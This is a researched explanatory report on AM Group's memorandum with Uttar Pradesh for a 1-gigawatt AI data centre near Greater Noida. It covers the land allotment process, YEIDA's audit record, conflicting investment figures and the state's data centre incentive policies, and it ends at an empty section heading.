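# The AM Green memorandum for a $25 billion, 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Uttar Pradesh

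## What was signed at Davos, and by whom

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, the Indian energy company AM Group signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with Invest UP, the investment promotion agency of the state of Uttar Pradesh. The MoU is for a very large artificial intelligence data centre near Greater Noida, a planned city south-east of Delhi. An MoU states what the parties intend to do, and courts do not normally enforce it as a contract.

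AM Group (2026) set out the terms in a press release. The company would invest about $25 billion in a 1-gigawatt (GW) centre holding about 500,000 "latest high-performance chipsets". It would build in phases, with the first capacity in 2028 and the full gigawatt by 2030. Wind, solar and pumped storage would provide carbon-free electricity day and night. Pumped storage uses surplus power to pump water uphill, then releases it through turbines when power is short. Such "24/7" carbon-free supply is demanding because it has to match consumption in every hour, whereas many companies buy enough renewable electricity to equal their yearly consumption but still draw on coal plants after dark.

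The state gave a different timetable on the day of the signing. Invest UP's *दावोस 2026* (2026), a Hindi press release, gives a target of 250 megawatts (MW) in operation within 24 months, or by January 2028, and full capacity by 2028. The 250 MW target is broadly consistent with the company's dates, but the company's own target for full capacity is two years later. Another official statement that day, reported by the news agency PTI in Rediff's *UP Govt, AM Green Group*, gave 2030 for the full gigawatt, as does Invest UP's later account of the trip, *World Economic Forum 2026*. The 2028 date for the whole project was probably a mistake or left over from an earlier plan. AM Group did not give a size for the 2028 portion until February, when it said 350 MW, according to pv magazine India's *AM Group commences development of 1 GW AI compute facility* (2026).

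### Megawatts and chips

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling that keep them running. Operators describe its size in units of electrical power because the power supply limits how much equipment can run at once. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. Both measure the rate of energy use, so the equipment in a 1 GW data centre can draw up to a gigawatt at any moment.

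There are two ways to count, and they give different answers for the same building. IT load is the power available to the computing equipment alone. Total power also covers everything else on the site, mostly the cooling, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Engineers call the ratio between the two the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total power}}{\text{IT load}}$$

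AM Group did not specify in its release whether the Greater Noida centre's 1 GW is IT load or total power. The difference depends on the centre's PUE, which would be 1 if every watt reached the computers. At an illustrative PUE of 1.4, an IT load of 1 GW would require 1.4 GW from outside, while a total supply of 1 GW would leave only about 0.71 GW for computing. AM Group's president, Mahesh Kolli, spoke in the release of "1 GW of compute capacity", which suggests IT load, though a press release quotation is weak evidence for an engineering definition.

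In November 2026 the data centre operator STTGDC opened a nearby facility in Noida with 22 MW of IT load, according to Makhana Mornings' *STTGDC’s Noida opening puts the next stage of AI infrastructure in focus* (2026). If AM Group's gigawatt is also IT load, its project would be about 45 times as large. The Noida building was not yet doing AI work when it opened. Neysa, an AI cloud company, had chosen it to house up to 9,000 processors in a first phase that should go live from the first quarter of 2027. Once a building has power and floor space, it still needs processors, networking and software before anyone can use it. "First capacity in 2028" could therefore mean either a building with power or a working computing service, which is harder to deliver.

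AM Group wrote "chipsets" without naming a manufacturer or model, but the only sensible reading is GPUs (graphics processing units) or something very similar. Manufacturers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires many small calculations that can run at the same time. Training and running an AI model requires the same kind of calculation, since most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, so GPUs now do most AI computing.

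### AM Group and its founders

According to Outlook Business' *Greenko's Green Ammonia Plant To Start Production In 2026*, Anil Chalamalasetty and Mahesh Kolli founded Greenko, a renewable energy company based in Hyderabad, and later set up AM Green. Chalamalasetty is group chairman of AM Group, and Kolli is group president. The company describes itself as "promoted by" Greenko's founders. In Indian business, a promoter is someone who sets up a company and usually controls it.

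So the two companies are linked through two people. AM Group relies on Greenko's solar, wind, hydropower and energy storage businesses in its Davos release, but nothing that either side has published makes Greenko a party to the memorandum. Invest UP blurred this on the first day by naming "Greenko Group" as the signatory in the headline of its Hindi release and AM Green Group in the body. AM Group's own release mostly describes Greenko's future. It says Greenko "will be" a 50 GW platform and "is building" 100 gigawatt-hours of storage, but gives no figure for what Greenko runs today.

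AM Group's own businesses were at an even earlier stage. The most advanced is ammonia, which is made from nitrogen and hydrogen and used mainly in fertiliser. Producers usually get the hydrogen from natural gas. AM Green Ammonia wants to get it by splitting water with renewable electricity at a former urea plant in Kakinada, on the coast of Andhra Pradesh. The company took its final investment decision, which commits it to building, in August 2024. H2Tech's *AM Green Ammonia reaches final investment decision on green ammonia project* (2024) gave the first plant's capacity as a million tonnes a year and the company's target as 5 million tonnes by 2030. It also named two shareholders besides the founders: Gentari, the clean energy arm of Malaysia's state oil company, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

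According to the Outlook Business headline, production was to begin in 2026. On 19 January 2026, the day before the signing in Davos, Prop News Time's *AM Green’s USD 10 billion green hydrogen and ammonia project in Kakinada* (2026) reported that the company would soon put up the first major piece of equipment. By June, according to S&P Global's *Germany hydrogen rules, Japan auctions to spur ammonia trade* (2026), the company was aiming to commission the project in July 2028 and had adjusted its expansion plans at two other sites, Kandla and Tuticorin. The 20 January version of the Davos release gave a target of 5 million tonnes of green ammonia by 2030, but the version issued the next day omitted the year.

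In October 2026 the company was still refitting the old fossil-fuel plant at Kakinada with equipment for splitting water, according to Ammonia Energy Association's *AM Green secures renewable ammonia offtake for 10 years* (2026). The July 2026 headline of Torgalkar's *Andhra fishermen fear loss of livelihood* (2026) reported that the plant had begun operations, but the summary under it calls the plant "proposed", and all the later evidence is of construction. The German energy company Uniper and the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara are to share the output of the first phase. The second phase won a ten-year purchase agreement, backed by German public money and worth at least €585 million from 2029. The Asian Development Bank and the Japanese government also signed financing agreements in October 2026, including a $100 million loan, according to Times of Oman's *India to build one of world's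 largest green ammonia plants* (2026).

AM Group's other businesses are at an earlier stage. In the Davos release, the company said it was "setting up" an aluminium plant with a capacity of a million tonnes a year and "developing production capabilities" for caustic soda, methanol, olefins (raw materials for plastics) and biofuels, including aviation fuel. It did not describe any of its industrial projects as finished or operating. The founders' experience of building and running large plants comes from Greenko.

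### One company under several names

AM Group announced the memorandum twice, in versions dated 20 and 21 January. In the first, carried by Singh (2026) in *AM Green Group Signs Landmark MoU with Uttar Pradesh Government*, "AM Green Group" was to build a "Data Center". In the second, the company was "AM Group" (AMG) and the data centre was a "High Performance Compute Hub". The money, the dates and the number of chips were the same in both. News organisations followed whichever version they had. For instance, IANS's *AM Green Group signs MoU with Uttar Pradesh* uses the older name, and Voice&Data (2026) uses the newer one.

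Several related or similar names need more care, because they belong to separate companies or separate projects:

- AM AI Labs is the affiliate that received a letter of intent for land in Uttar Pradesh, as Power Line's *AM Group commences development of gigawatt scale AI compute hub* (2026) reported. A letter of intent is a land authority's written offer to allot named plots if the applicant meets its conditions. The Davos release has the name as "AMG AI labs".
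- AM Intelligence is the group's AI infrastructure company. It announced a goal of 1 GW of rentable computing worldwide, according to Rediff's *AM Intelligence To Invest Over $20 Billion In AI Data Centres* (2026). That gigawatt is easy to confuse with the one in Greater Noida.
- AM AI Factory (Vizag) Pvt Ltd won approval in August 2026 for a 512 MW data centre in Visakhapatnam, in Andhra Pradesh. Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026) named no parent company. The name suggests a connection with AM Group but does not establish one, and the project is in a different state in any case.

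### The state's side of the table

Invest UP, which coordinated Uttar Pradesh's programme at Davos, is the state's "investment promotion and facilitation agency" (Invest UP, *UP Secures ₹9,750 Crore MoUs at Davos 2026*, 2026). It works to attract investors and helps them through the state's procedures. A different body, the Yamuna Expressway Industrial Development Authority (YEIDA), allots land in the project area.

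Suresh Kumar Khanna, the state's minister for finance and parliamentary affairs, led the delegation. It also included Deepak Kumar, the commissioner for infrastructure and industrial development; Amit Singh, from the chief minister's office; Vijay Kiran Anand, the chief executive of Invest UP; and Inderjit Singh, who directs the state's renewable energy agency. Invest UP's later account named the two people who signed another agreement that week, with the power company NTPC Green Energy, but not those who signed AM Group's. AM Group's release mentions only an exchange of the document in front of senior officials and company leaders.

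The delegation returned with 31 memoranda worth nearly 3 lakh crore rupees, News On AIR (2026) reported. AM Group's memorandum accounts for most of that sum. Officials called it the largest investment commitment the state had ever secured, according to ThePrint's *Hyperscale data centre, waste-to-energy projects* (2026).

### 2.2 or 2.7 lakh crore rupees

Indian reports give large numbers in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so the "5 lakh" chips in some accounts are the same 500,000. A lakh crore is one trillion. At the exchange rate of January 2026, a crore of rupees was worth about $110,000 and a lakh crore about $11 billion.

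Some reports put the investment at 2.2 lakh crore rupees and others at 2.7, a gap of more than $5 billion. The exchange rate settles most of it. On the day of the signing the rupee closed at 90.97 to the dollar, according to ThePrint's *Rupee falls 7 paise to settle at record low of 90.97* (2026):

$$25 \text{ billion} \times 90.97 \approx 2.27 \text{ trillion rupees} = 2.27 \text{ lakh crore}$$

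The lower figure is therefore the correct one with its last digit dropped. ThePrint's figure for the deal, 2.29 lakh crore, also matches $25 billion, because the rupee kept falling that week. ThePrint recorded closing rates of 91.65 on 21 January and 91.58 on 22 January, and $25 billion converts to 2.29 lakh crore at either rate.

The higher figure comes from Khanna. Asianet Newsable's *UP inks MoU for 1GW AI hub with AM Green at WEF* (2026) quoted him as calling the project "an investment of Rs 2.7 lakh crore". At that day's exchange rate, this would be about $29.7 billion, nearly a fifth more than the $25 billion the company announced.

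Khanna's figure of 2.7 lakh crore is most likely 2.27 with a digit dropped. Voice&Data did write "more than" $25 billion, so the minister may have known of a larger commitment, but the state's own totals fit 2.27 better. The other Davos commitments that Invest UP listed with a price add up to roughly 0.58 lakh crore. Adding 2.27 gives 2.85, which matches the state's "nearly 3", whereas adding 2.7 gives 3.28, and any deals missing from the list would widen the gap. ThePrint reported a total of over 2.45 lakh crore for all the Davos agreements, which is less than Khanna's figure for this project alone. The interview is also inconsistent about the state's target for 2030, which is six gigawatts in the reporter's summary and one gigawatt in the minister's quoted words.

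### The intended users and the missing names

AM Group listed four kinds of customer in its release: "hyperscalers", the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google; "frontier labs", which develop the most advanced AI models; ordinary businesses; and India's "sovereign AI initiatives", government-backed efforts to have AI under the country's own control. The company added that the centre would give Indian developers wider access to chips. These groups buy different things. A hyperscaler may want a building with power for its own machines, while a small developer wants to rent a few processors or pay for a finished model by the token, the fragment of text in which AI companies measure what their models read and write.

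No customer or lender is named in any of the January announcements. AM Group wrote that it would establish the hub with a total investment of about $25 billion, but did not say how much of that would be its own money and how much would be borrowed. It expected the project to attract "significant foreign direct investment", so some of the capital would presumably come from foreign backers, whom it did not name.

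It is also uncertain who would run the campus. Oladimeji (2026), in *AM Group To Establish 1GW Data Center Campus in Northern India*, described the memorandum as non-binding and said it was unclear whether AM Group would operate the site itself or bring in a data centre company. The group's February announcement suggested it would operate the site itself. It described a "fully vertically integrated" platform in which the group would own the power supply and offer everything from the building and chips to software and applications, selling computing as "AI Pods as a Service" or "Tokens as a Service". This is a statement of ambition, and an experienced operator could still come in. The January release mentions no large data centre belonging to the group.

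Neither party has published the memorandum, so outsiders cannot check whether the 250 MW in 24 months was an agreed term, what Uttar Pradesh promised in return, or whether the document lapses if nothing happens by a certain date.

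## From memorandum to building site

The Davos memorandum did not give AM Group any land. Invest UP signed it, but YEIDA controls the plots and allocates them through its own procedure. Some clauses of the memorandum may be binding, since parties often make the terms on confidentiality or costs enforceable even when the rest is not. AM Group would still need a separate agreement with YEIDA before it could start any work on the site.

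### The letter of intent

The company took its first step towards that agreement within a month. On 12 February 2026, YEIDA's chief executive, Rakesh Kumar Singh, gave AM Group's representatives a letter of intent, as Rahul M reported in *Yogi Govt Clears Mega AI Data Hub On 289 Acres* (2026). It covered 289 acres (117 hectares), 114 in Sector 28 and 175 in Sector 8D. YEIDA divides its territory into numbered sectors, each with a planned use.

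AM Group gave a later date, saying in its release that YEIDA had issued the letter "today" to the group's affiliate AM AI Labs. Visit in Rajasthan's *AM Group gets land allocation LOI from YEIDA* places that announcement on a Monday, which would be 16 February. But Rahul M's article appeared on the evening of the 12th, so the letter must have existed by then. The company probably waited a few days to publicise it.

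The letter is worth more than the memorandum because it comes from the body that controls the land. But Indian courts generally treat a letter of intent as a sign that the parties expect to make a contract later, unless the wording shows that they meant to be bound at once. None of the published accounts gives a price, conditions or an expiry date, so outsiders cannot tell how easily either side could withdraw. YEIDA also issues these letters in batches. In October 2026 it gave them to 25 companies on one day, for about 95 acres in total, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *YEIDA Investment* (2026).

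### How much of the gigawatt fits on 289 acres

The company and the state gave different accounts of what the land is for. AM Group tied the letter to its first two phases, of 150 MW and 200 MW, and Dey (2026), in *AM Group Secures LoI from YEIDA for Land Allocation*, reported it that way. Rahul M connected the 289 acres with the whole 1 GW project, as did the officials in Millennium Post's *AM Group inks MoU with ‘Invest UP’*. The two readings imply very different densities:

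$$\frac{350 \text{ MW}}{289 \text{ acres}} \approx 1.2 \text{ MW per acre} \qquad \frac{1000 \text{ MW}}{289 \text{ acres}} \approx 3.5 \text{ MW per acre}$$

Both are physically plausible. YEIDA has a data centre park in Sector 28, where it has offered plots of about five acres for facilities of up to 40 MW. At that maximum density of roughly 8 MW per acre, the full gigawatt could fit on 289 acres. But if the land is only for the first 350 MW, and AM Group builds the rest at the same density as that first phase, it will need about 540 more acres. Neither side has identified any additional land, so almost two-thirds of the project would have no site.

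One possible explanation is that the company's two phases are the two parcels, with 150 MW on the 114 acres and 200 MW on the 175. Millennium Post referred to "Letters of Intent" in the plural, so YEIDA may have issued one for each sector. This is a guess, though the densities would be similar, at 1.3 and 1.1 MW per acre. Industrial Automation India (2026) also tied AM AI Labs' letter to all 289 acres, so the company and the state seem to have been describing the same land. AM Group has not said whether it would add its later phases on the same plots or look for others.

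### From the letter to a lease

The best guide to what comes next is CAG's *Working of Yamuna Expressway Industrial Development Authority* (2024), a report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. Its chapter *Allotment of Properties* sets out the order of the steps. The closest published model for the terms is YEIDA's *Allotment under Data Center Park* (2023), the brochure for five plots that YEIDA offered in Sector 28 in January 2024.

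The table uses the 2024 terms for every step after the letter of intent, but AM Group's terms could differ. YEIDA wrote the brochure for much smaller plots, and it sends foreign investors' applications through Invest UP to a separate committee. CAG also found that YEIDA had no standard manual, so its terms varied between schemes and from year to year.

| Step | What it commits the parties to | Where it can fail | AM Group by December 2026 |
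|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Intentions only, as a rule | Either side can normally walk away | Signed on 20 January |
| Letter of intent | YEIDA offers named land on conditions | The company misses a condition, or YEIDA does not follow up | Received in February |
| Allotment letter | YEIDA assigns a plot at a set price; the company owes 30% within 60 days | If the company does not pay, YEIDA cancels and keeps some or all of the deposit | None reported |
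| Lease deed and possession | YEIDA hands over the land for 90 years; the company owes the other 70% in ten half-yearly instalments with interest, plus yearly rent of 2.5% of the price | After three missed instalments YEIDA can cancel and keep up to 20% of the price | None reported |
| Building plan | YEIDA approves the drawings and the company builds to them | YEIDA can make the company correct any departures from the plan | Has to wait for the lease |
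| Environmental clearance and fire safety | The company obtains these approvals itself from the responsible authorities | Ignoring the requirement breaches the terms of the allotment | Unconfirmed |
| Completion | The company has the building finished and working within 48 months of the lease | After any extensions, YEIDA can take back the plot with everything on it and keep 20% of the price | Has to wait for the lease |

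Under YEIDA's timetable, a company could take possession of a plot about five months after receiving its allotment letter, plus however long YEIDA's staff take to draw up the lease plan. The company can also pay for extensions, such as delaying the lease signing by up to 180 days for a charge of up to 3% of the price.

The early payments are small for a project of this size. In January 2024 YEIDA was asking about 14,000 rupees per square metre in Sector 28, before surcharges for better-located plots. At that price 289 acres would cost about 1,640 crore rupees, or $180 million, and the company would have to pay 30% (about $54 million) before signing the lease. Land near the airport has probably become more expensive since then, and Sector 8D may have its own rate. But even at double the price, the land would cost less than 2% of the $25 billion. Missing the first payment would therefore be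 a bad sign, but making it would be only weak evidence that AM Group can finance the data centre.

Two of the 2024 conditions would matter more to investors. A company cannot mortgage its plot until it has paid the first 30%, and even then YEIDA has first claim on the property for any unpaid dues. The original owners must also keep at least 51% of the company until the data centre is working or until five years after the allotment, whichever is later. If YEIDA applied the same rule here, the foreign backers AM Group hopes for could buy a large minority stake in AM AI Labs early on but not take control.

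### Whether development had "commenced"

AM Group said in its February release that it "has commenced development" of the project. If it meant construction, this was wrong. According to the release, as carried by the news site Indtoday, the company had a letter "towards allocation of land parcels". YEIDA gives a company possession only when the lease is signed, and construction comes later, after YEIDA has approved the building plan.

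The trade press used "commences development" in its headlines, which most readers would take to mean that work had begun on the site. But developers also use "development" for the studies, design work and applications that come before construction, and AM Group may well have started on those.

No allotment or lease for AM Group had come to light by early December 2026, almost ten months after the letter. YEIDA had probably not allotted the land, since the state publicises much smaller allotments and would be unlikely to keep quiet about the largest investment it has ever secured. In May the chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, personally handed allotment letters to 17 companies investing a total of 5,000 crore rupees, according to Business Today's *Yogi hands allotment letters to 17 firms* (2026). AM Group's project is worth about 45 times that total. In October Jagran's *यमुना प्राधिकरण की बड़ी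 पहल* (2026) reported that YEIDA had allotted five plots, three of them for clothing factories, with a combined investment of 450 crore rupees.

Other large projects in the area have moved faster. The solar company SAEL announced a factory in July 2025 and had 200 acres by November, judging by the dated headlines in Energetica India's *Yamuna Expressway Industrial Development Authority*. CESC Green Power, another solar manufacturer, announced its factory in September 2025 and was among the 17 companies in May, with 100 acres, as Indian Masterminds reported. The waits were about four and eight months. AM Group wants more land than either company, as well as a gigawatt of electricity, which could explain a longer wait.

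The industry database Baxtel still lists the site as "planned", its label for projects that have not started construction. The label may be out of date, because Baxtel's *AM Group* page includes news from late October 2026 but its description of the project dates from the January announcement.

### The site

The two sectors are close to Noida International Airport, in the area YEIDA is developing along the Yamuna Expressway, which runs from Greater Noida to Agra. The airport has opened, and demand for land around it is rising quickly, according to a 2026 Moneycontrol Hindi report on new housing and hotel plots. In September 2026 YEIDA put ten plots in Sectors 28 and 29 up for electronic auction, and Moneycontrol Hindi's *नोएडा एयरपोर्ट के पास सुनहरा मौका!* (2026) presented the airport, the expressway and a planned film city as their main attractions. If AM Group let its offer lapse, YEIDA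 should easily find other takers for the land.

A senior YEIDA official told Millennium Post that the airport gave the AM Group project "strategic importance". But a data centre, unlike a factory that ships goods, depends much more on electricity, water and fibre-optic cable than on an airport. Basic services in Sector 8D, which has the larger of the two parcels, were still at the planning stage. Jagran reported on 12 September 2026 that YEIDA was inviting proposals from consultants to plan the internal roads, sewers, drinking water and power supply for Sectors 8 and 8D. It had not yet appointed a consultant or a builder.

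Jagran named several companies with land in the two sectors, including the machinery maker CNH, which has 100 acres in Sector 8D. AM Group was not among them, but the newspaper gave the names only as examples, so the omission does not prove that AM Group had no allotment. Perhaps more telling, Jagran described both sectors as a future manufacturing hub for solar equipment, vehicles and electronics, and did not mention a data centre that would take up 175 acres of one of them.

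A determined company could start without the missing services. The chief minister had already laid foundation stones in Sector 8 for SAEL and Amber Enterprises. Amber had received its allotment letter only in January, the same week as the Davos signing, as Rahul M reported in *UP CM Yogi Adityanath Hands Over Land Allotment Letters To Investors* (2026). However, laying a foundation stone is a ceremony, and a large data centre cannot run without permanent power and water. Under the 2024 terms, the company accepts its plot "as is where is", so it could not easily hold YEIDA responsible for the state of the ground.

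### How YEIDA got the land from farmers

Most of YEIDA's territory was farmland. CAG's *Acquisition of Land* counts 13,463 hectares that YEIDA acquired between 2005 and 2021. YEIDA got 77% of this through compulsory purchase under the colonial Land Acquisition Act of 1894 and bought another 17% directly from the owners. The remaining 6% was village council land that the state took back. The audit does not give separate figures for Sectors 28 and 8D.

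Under the 1894 law, the government had to announce which land it wanted and hear the owners' objections before taking possession. An urgency clause allowed it to skip the hearing. CAG examined 26 proposals for land for YEIDA's township and the expressway company's property developments, and found that YEIDA had invoked the clause in 25, with the same stock justification. CAG rejected the practice because YEIDA went on to give companies three or four years to build, so a hearing would have done no harm. India's Supreme Court had rejected much the same argument for urgency in 2011, in a case about a neighbouring authority's land.

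The shortcut often saved little time. YEIDA waited between 137 and 1,373 days for possession of the land in those 25 proposals. After the court rulings, another 36 proposals covering 6,421 hectares lapsed, and by March 2021 YEIDA had acquired only 11% of that land. It has since relied mainly on direct purchase.

This history could still cost AM Group money. Under the 2024 terms, if a court, the government or YEIDA increases the farmers' compensation, YEIDA recovers the extra from the companies on the land, in proportion to their plots, so the price in an allotment letter is not final. In August 2026 YEIDA's board approved a revision of its land rates for farmers, as The Pioneer's *YEIDA board meeting* (2026) reported. The new rates mainly affect future purchases, but YEIDA would have to buy more land if AM Group needed another 540 acres.

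### What became of earlier projects

YEIDA has a poor record of getting companies to build on the land it allots. In CAG's *Allotment of Industrial, Institutional, Mixed Land Use and Other Properties*, the auditor followed every plot that YEIDA had allotted up to March 2021. For industrial plots, the numbers shrink at every step:

| Stage reached by April 2022 | Industrial plots |
|---|---|
| Allotted | 2,428 |
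| YEIDA issued the checklist for a lease | 453 |
| Company signed the lease | 59 |
| Project complete | 0 |

The table is a little unfair to YEIDA, because 58% of these allotments were made in 2020-21 and those companies had had little time to build. Applicants to a 2009 scheme had much longer, and that scheme is also a closer match for AM Group because it offered plots of 25 to 250 acres. YEIDA allotted 14 plots and later cancelled one allotment. The other 13 applicants signed leases, but more than ten years later only three had approved drawings and none had finished building. YEIDA had neither fined them nor cancelled their leases. Several were educational trusts, and AM Group's founders have far more experience of large construction projects. But the scheme shows that a company can hold a YEIDA lease for a decade without building anything.

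Some delays were YEIDA's own fault. In October 2009 it sent reservation letters to seven applicants under the same scheme and asked each for 10% of the price. They waited until February 2011 for their allotment letters because YEIDA did not yet have the land. AM Group is in a similar position with its letter of intent, and the published reports do not make clear whether YEIDA holds all 289 acres free of disputes. CAG found that YEIDA had often allotted plots without making sure of this.

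CAG also described a planned park of garment factories that began, like AM Group's project, with a memorandum. The state government, YEIDA and an association of clothing exporters signed it in January 2018. YEIDA allotted the first plots in April 2020, and 54 companies had land by May 2021. None of the factories was complete when the auditors checked in April 2022.

The largest plot in the audit went to JPSK Sports, which received 1,085 hectares and leased most of it. YEIDA cancelled the allotment in February 2020 over unpaid dues and unfinished work. The state had exempted the company from 86 crore rupees of stamp duty and could not recover the money because YEIDA had never asked for a bank guarantee. The neighbouring city of Noida, where development began in 1976, has done better, but only 33% of its industrial area was functional by March 2020, according to NDTV's report on another CAG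 audit.

YEIDA has been more active since then, allotting plots for more than 65 industrial units in 2025-26, according to Free Press Journal's *Yogi Govt’s Mega Push*. Most of the plots were small. The 28 units in its main industrial scheme received about 57 acres in total, a fifth of what AM Group wants.

Official totals like these are a poor measure of what gets built because they count allotments and planned spending, whereas CAG counted finished projects. Adding up news reports can also count the same investment twice. For instance, CESC announced its solar factory as a 3,000 crore rupee investment in September 2025, and the factory appeared again among the 17 allotments of May 2026. The Davos total is an even poorer measure, since most of it is AM Group's own project, which has no reported allotment.

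Two companies have gone further than AM Group with data centres in Sector 28. In November 2023 YEIDA allotted neighbouring plots of 20,000 square metres (about five acres) each to Sify Infinite Spaces, which already had a data centre project in Noida, and to Jackson, a maker of solar equipment and generators that was new to data centres. They planned to invest 1,757 crore rupees between them, according to ThePrint's *Sify, Jackson get land for data centres near Noida airport*. YEIDA had offered five plots and received only three applications. It tried again with the January 2024 scheme, whose five plots totalled about 26 acres, less than a quarter of what AM Group wants in the sector.

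If Sify and Jackson have the same 48 months to build, and signed their leases as quickly as YEIDA's timetable allows, their deadline is around the spring of 2028. AM Group wants its first 350 MW running in 2028 too, but has not yet received an allotment letter.

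## What the state offers and what it expects

In its January release, AM Group listed Uttar Pradesh's "favourable Data Center Policy" among the advantages of the site. The policy at the time was the Government of Uttar Pradesh's *Uttar Pradesh Data Center Policy 2021* (2021), a five-year scheme of subsidies and relaxed building rules. Business Standard's *Uttar Pradesh Data Centre Policy, 2021* (2026) dates its notification to 9 April 2021, which would put its end in April 2026. Indian Infrastructure's *Uttar Pradesh government approves AI-ready data centre policy 2026* reported that it had already expired in January. On either date, the policy was of little use to AM Group, which plans to open in 2028, because companies had to invest and start commercial operation within the five years unless a state committee extended the period.

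The Government of Uttar Pradesh's *UP Data Centre Policy 2026* (2026) repealed and replaced the state's 2021 policy six months after Davos. It took effect through an order of 9 July 2026 and runs until July 2031 unless the state changes it sooner. CSIS's *States Weekly* (2026) still called the new policy a draft in September, and Business Standard's guide to the 2021 policy, from the end of that month, reads as though the old one still applied. But the official text of the new policy carries the number and date of the order that notified it.

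A centre opening in 2028 would therefore come under the 2026 rules. Companies approved under the old policy keep its benefits, but AM Group cannot be one of them. According to the Government of Uttar Pradesh, the total capacity proposed under that policy is 644 MW, which is less than the 1 GW planned for AM Group's centre alone.

### One project against the state's targets

The 2021 policy originally aimed for 250 MW of capacity and 20,000 crore rupees of investment statewide. An amendment in 2022 raised this to 900 MW, 30,000 crore rupees and eight large parks, according to Elets eGov's *UP Data Centre Revolution*. AM Group's 1 GW project alone would exceed the amended capacity target by about 11%, and its investment of 2.27 lakh crore (227,000 crore) rupees would be about seven and a half times the investment target.

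The state's target works out at 33 crore per megawatt, against AM Group's 227 crore, because the state was planning for a cheaper kind of building. A conventional data centre company mostly pays for the building, power supply and cooling, and its customers bring their own computers, whereas AM Group's total seems to include the chips.

The 2026 policy aims for another 2 GW of capacity and more than ₹2 lakh crore of investment. On paper, AM Group would supply half of that capacity and all of the investment. By the state's count, the old policy had produced 133 MW in commercial operation. The state also counted 29 data centre MoUs worth ₹1.36 lakh crore in total, less than AM Group's memorandum alone, and ₹21,343 crore of investment attracted, about 16% of the MoU total.

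### What a park receives

Both policies sort data centres by size. A park has at least 40 MW, and a unit has more than 2 MW but less than 40. Edge centres are small sites close to their users, and to qualify, a company has to propose at least 25 at once under the amended 2021 policy or at least 10 under the new one. AM Group's project would be a park from its first phase, which is 150 MW.

| Incentive for a park | 2021 policy, as amended in 2022 | 2026 policy |
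|---|---|---|
| Interest on loans | The state refunds 60% for seven years, up to 10 crore a year and 50 crore in total | Same, with up to 4 crore a year and 20 crore in total extra for AI chips and green operation |
| Land bought or leased from a state body | 25% off in western and central districts, 50% off in poorer regions; at most 75 crore or 7.5% of project cost, whichever is less | Same percentages, with no cap in the land clause |
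| Stamp duty, a tax on property deals | None on the first transaction, half on the second | Same, for land from a government body |
| Second grid connection | The state pays, for the first eight parks | The state refunds the cheaper of the two, for the first eight parks or 2 GW |
| Transmission charges | 50–100% off, mostly for 25 years | 50–100% off for 25 years, for the first eight parks or 2 GW |
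| Reliability certificate | No refund in the 2021 text | The state refunds 25% or 50% of the fee, depending on the grade |

Under a different package for units, the state pays 7% of their equipment costs, up to 20 crore spread over ten years, and exempts them from electricity duty for ten years. The incentives listed for parks do not include a duty exemption. A company that fits two categories has to choose one.

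Any project costing more than 200 crore needs state cabinet approval. The company applies through an online portal, and two committees of officials review the proposal before it goes to the cabinet. If the cabinet approves, the state's electronics corporation issues a letter of comfort, an order that lists the incentives and their conditions. The company then has three years to start operating, or five if it has committed to 200 MW. If AM Group received its letter in early 2027, it would have until early 2032.

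A park can claim money from the state only once it has 40 MW in commercial operation. The land subsidy goes to the body that sold the land, which adjusts the company's instalments. The main exception to the wait is stamp duty, which the company saves at the outset, but it has to provide a bank guarantee for the same amount.

The policy also requires the land authority to bring electricity, water, sewers and a road to a park's gate, which would matter in Sector 8D because it is unserviced. Once a park is complete and its full lease rent has been paid, only the authority's board can approve cancelling the lease.

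### Caps written for smaller buildings

The interest subsidy shows how small these sums are for AM Group. At an illustrative interest rate of 9%, a loan of about 185 crore rupees ($20 million) would reach the basic cap of 10 crore a year. If AM Group borrowed half of its $25 billion at that rate, it would owe about 10,000 crore a year in interest, and the state would refund 0.1% of that.

The bonus for AI chips has the same problem. A park qualifies for it with 700 processors capable of "FP64", a very precise form of arithmetic that scientific simulations need but most AI work does not. AM Group wants about 500,000 chips and would get the same 10 crore as a park with 700.

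The new clause doesn't cap the land discount. At YEIDA's January 2024 price, 25% off 289 acres would save about ₹410 crore, compared with the old maximum of ₹75 crore. The stamp duty exemption might save another ₹100 crore, since the duty is a few per cent of the price. With the maximum interest subsidy of ₹70 crore, the total is roughly ₹580 crore, or $64 million. This is about a quarter of 1% of the planned investment, too little to determine whether anyone builds the centre.

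The discount on transmission charges could be worth far more, because it has no limit in rupees and lasts for 25 years. But AM Group could miss it if other parks take all the places first. Eight parks of the minimum size would be enough to do that, with a combined capacity of only 320 MW, and the cabinet would then have to approve an extension. The policy does not define when a park counts as "established", so it is unclear whether an early approval would reserve a place.

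### The special package

For projects above 500 MW, the cabinet can approve a customised package of incentives. The clause sets no ceiling or formula, but the government must consider the project's pioneering nature, its regional significance and the jobs it could create. AM Group's first two phases total only 350 MW, so the company would have to apply for the whole gigawatt to qualify. The policy requires applicants to disclose all their phases at the start.

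It is not known whether AM Group has asked for such a package. Neither its announcement nor Rahul M's report on the letter of intent mentioned one, and no cabinet approval was publicly known by early December 2026. In June, Indian Infrastructure's *Uttar Pradesh government targets 9 per cent share of India's data centre* (2026) still listed AM Green among "potential investors" who had expressed interest in a combined 5,410 MW. AM Group could be discussing a request privately, though an approval would probably be public by now.

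### Whether AM Group can use its own chips

Both policies exclude "captive" data centres, which a company builds for its own use. In the 2021 policy, the exclusion appears in the definition of a unit, but its wording ("Captive Data Centers shall not be considered under this policy") could also cover parks. The 2026 policy excludes captive units and captive edge centres but has no matching sentence for parks.

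A park that served only its owner would still have trouble collecting state incentives, because the new policy dates the start of commercial operation from the first invoice to "an external customer" for services such as hosting or cloud computing. AM Group could own and run every chip and still qualify by renting computing power to outside customers. Selling tokens should also count as a cloud service, though the policy does not mention it.

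If AM AI Labs owned the building and its sister company AM Intelligence were the only tenant, the state would have to decide whether an affiliate is an external customer, because the policy has no rule on this. The policy also excludes leased equipment from the investment that counts towards subsidies, so chips that AM Group rented from a finance company would not qualify. This would be a minor loss because the subsidy caps are low.

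### The national tax holiday

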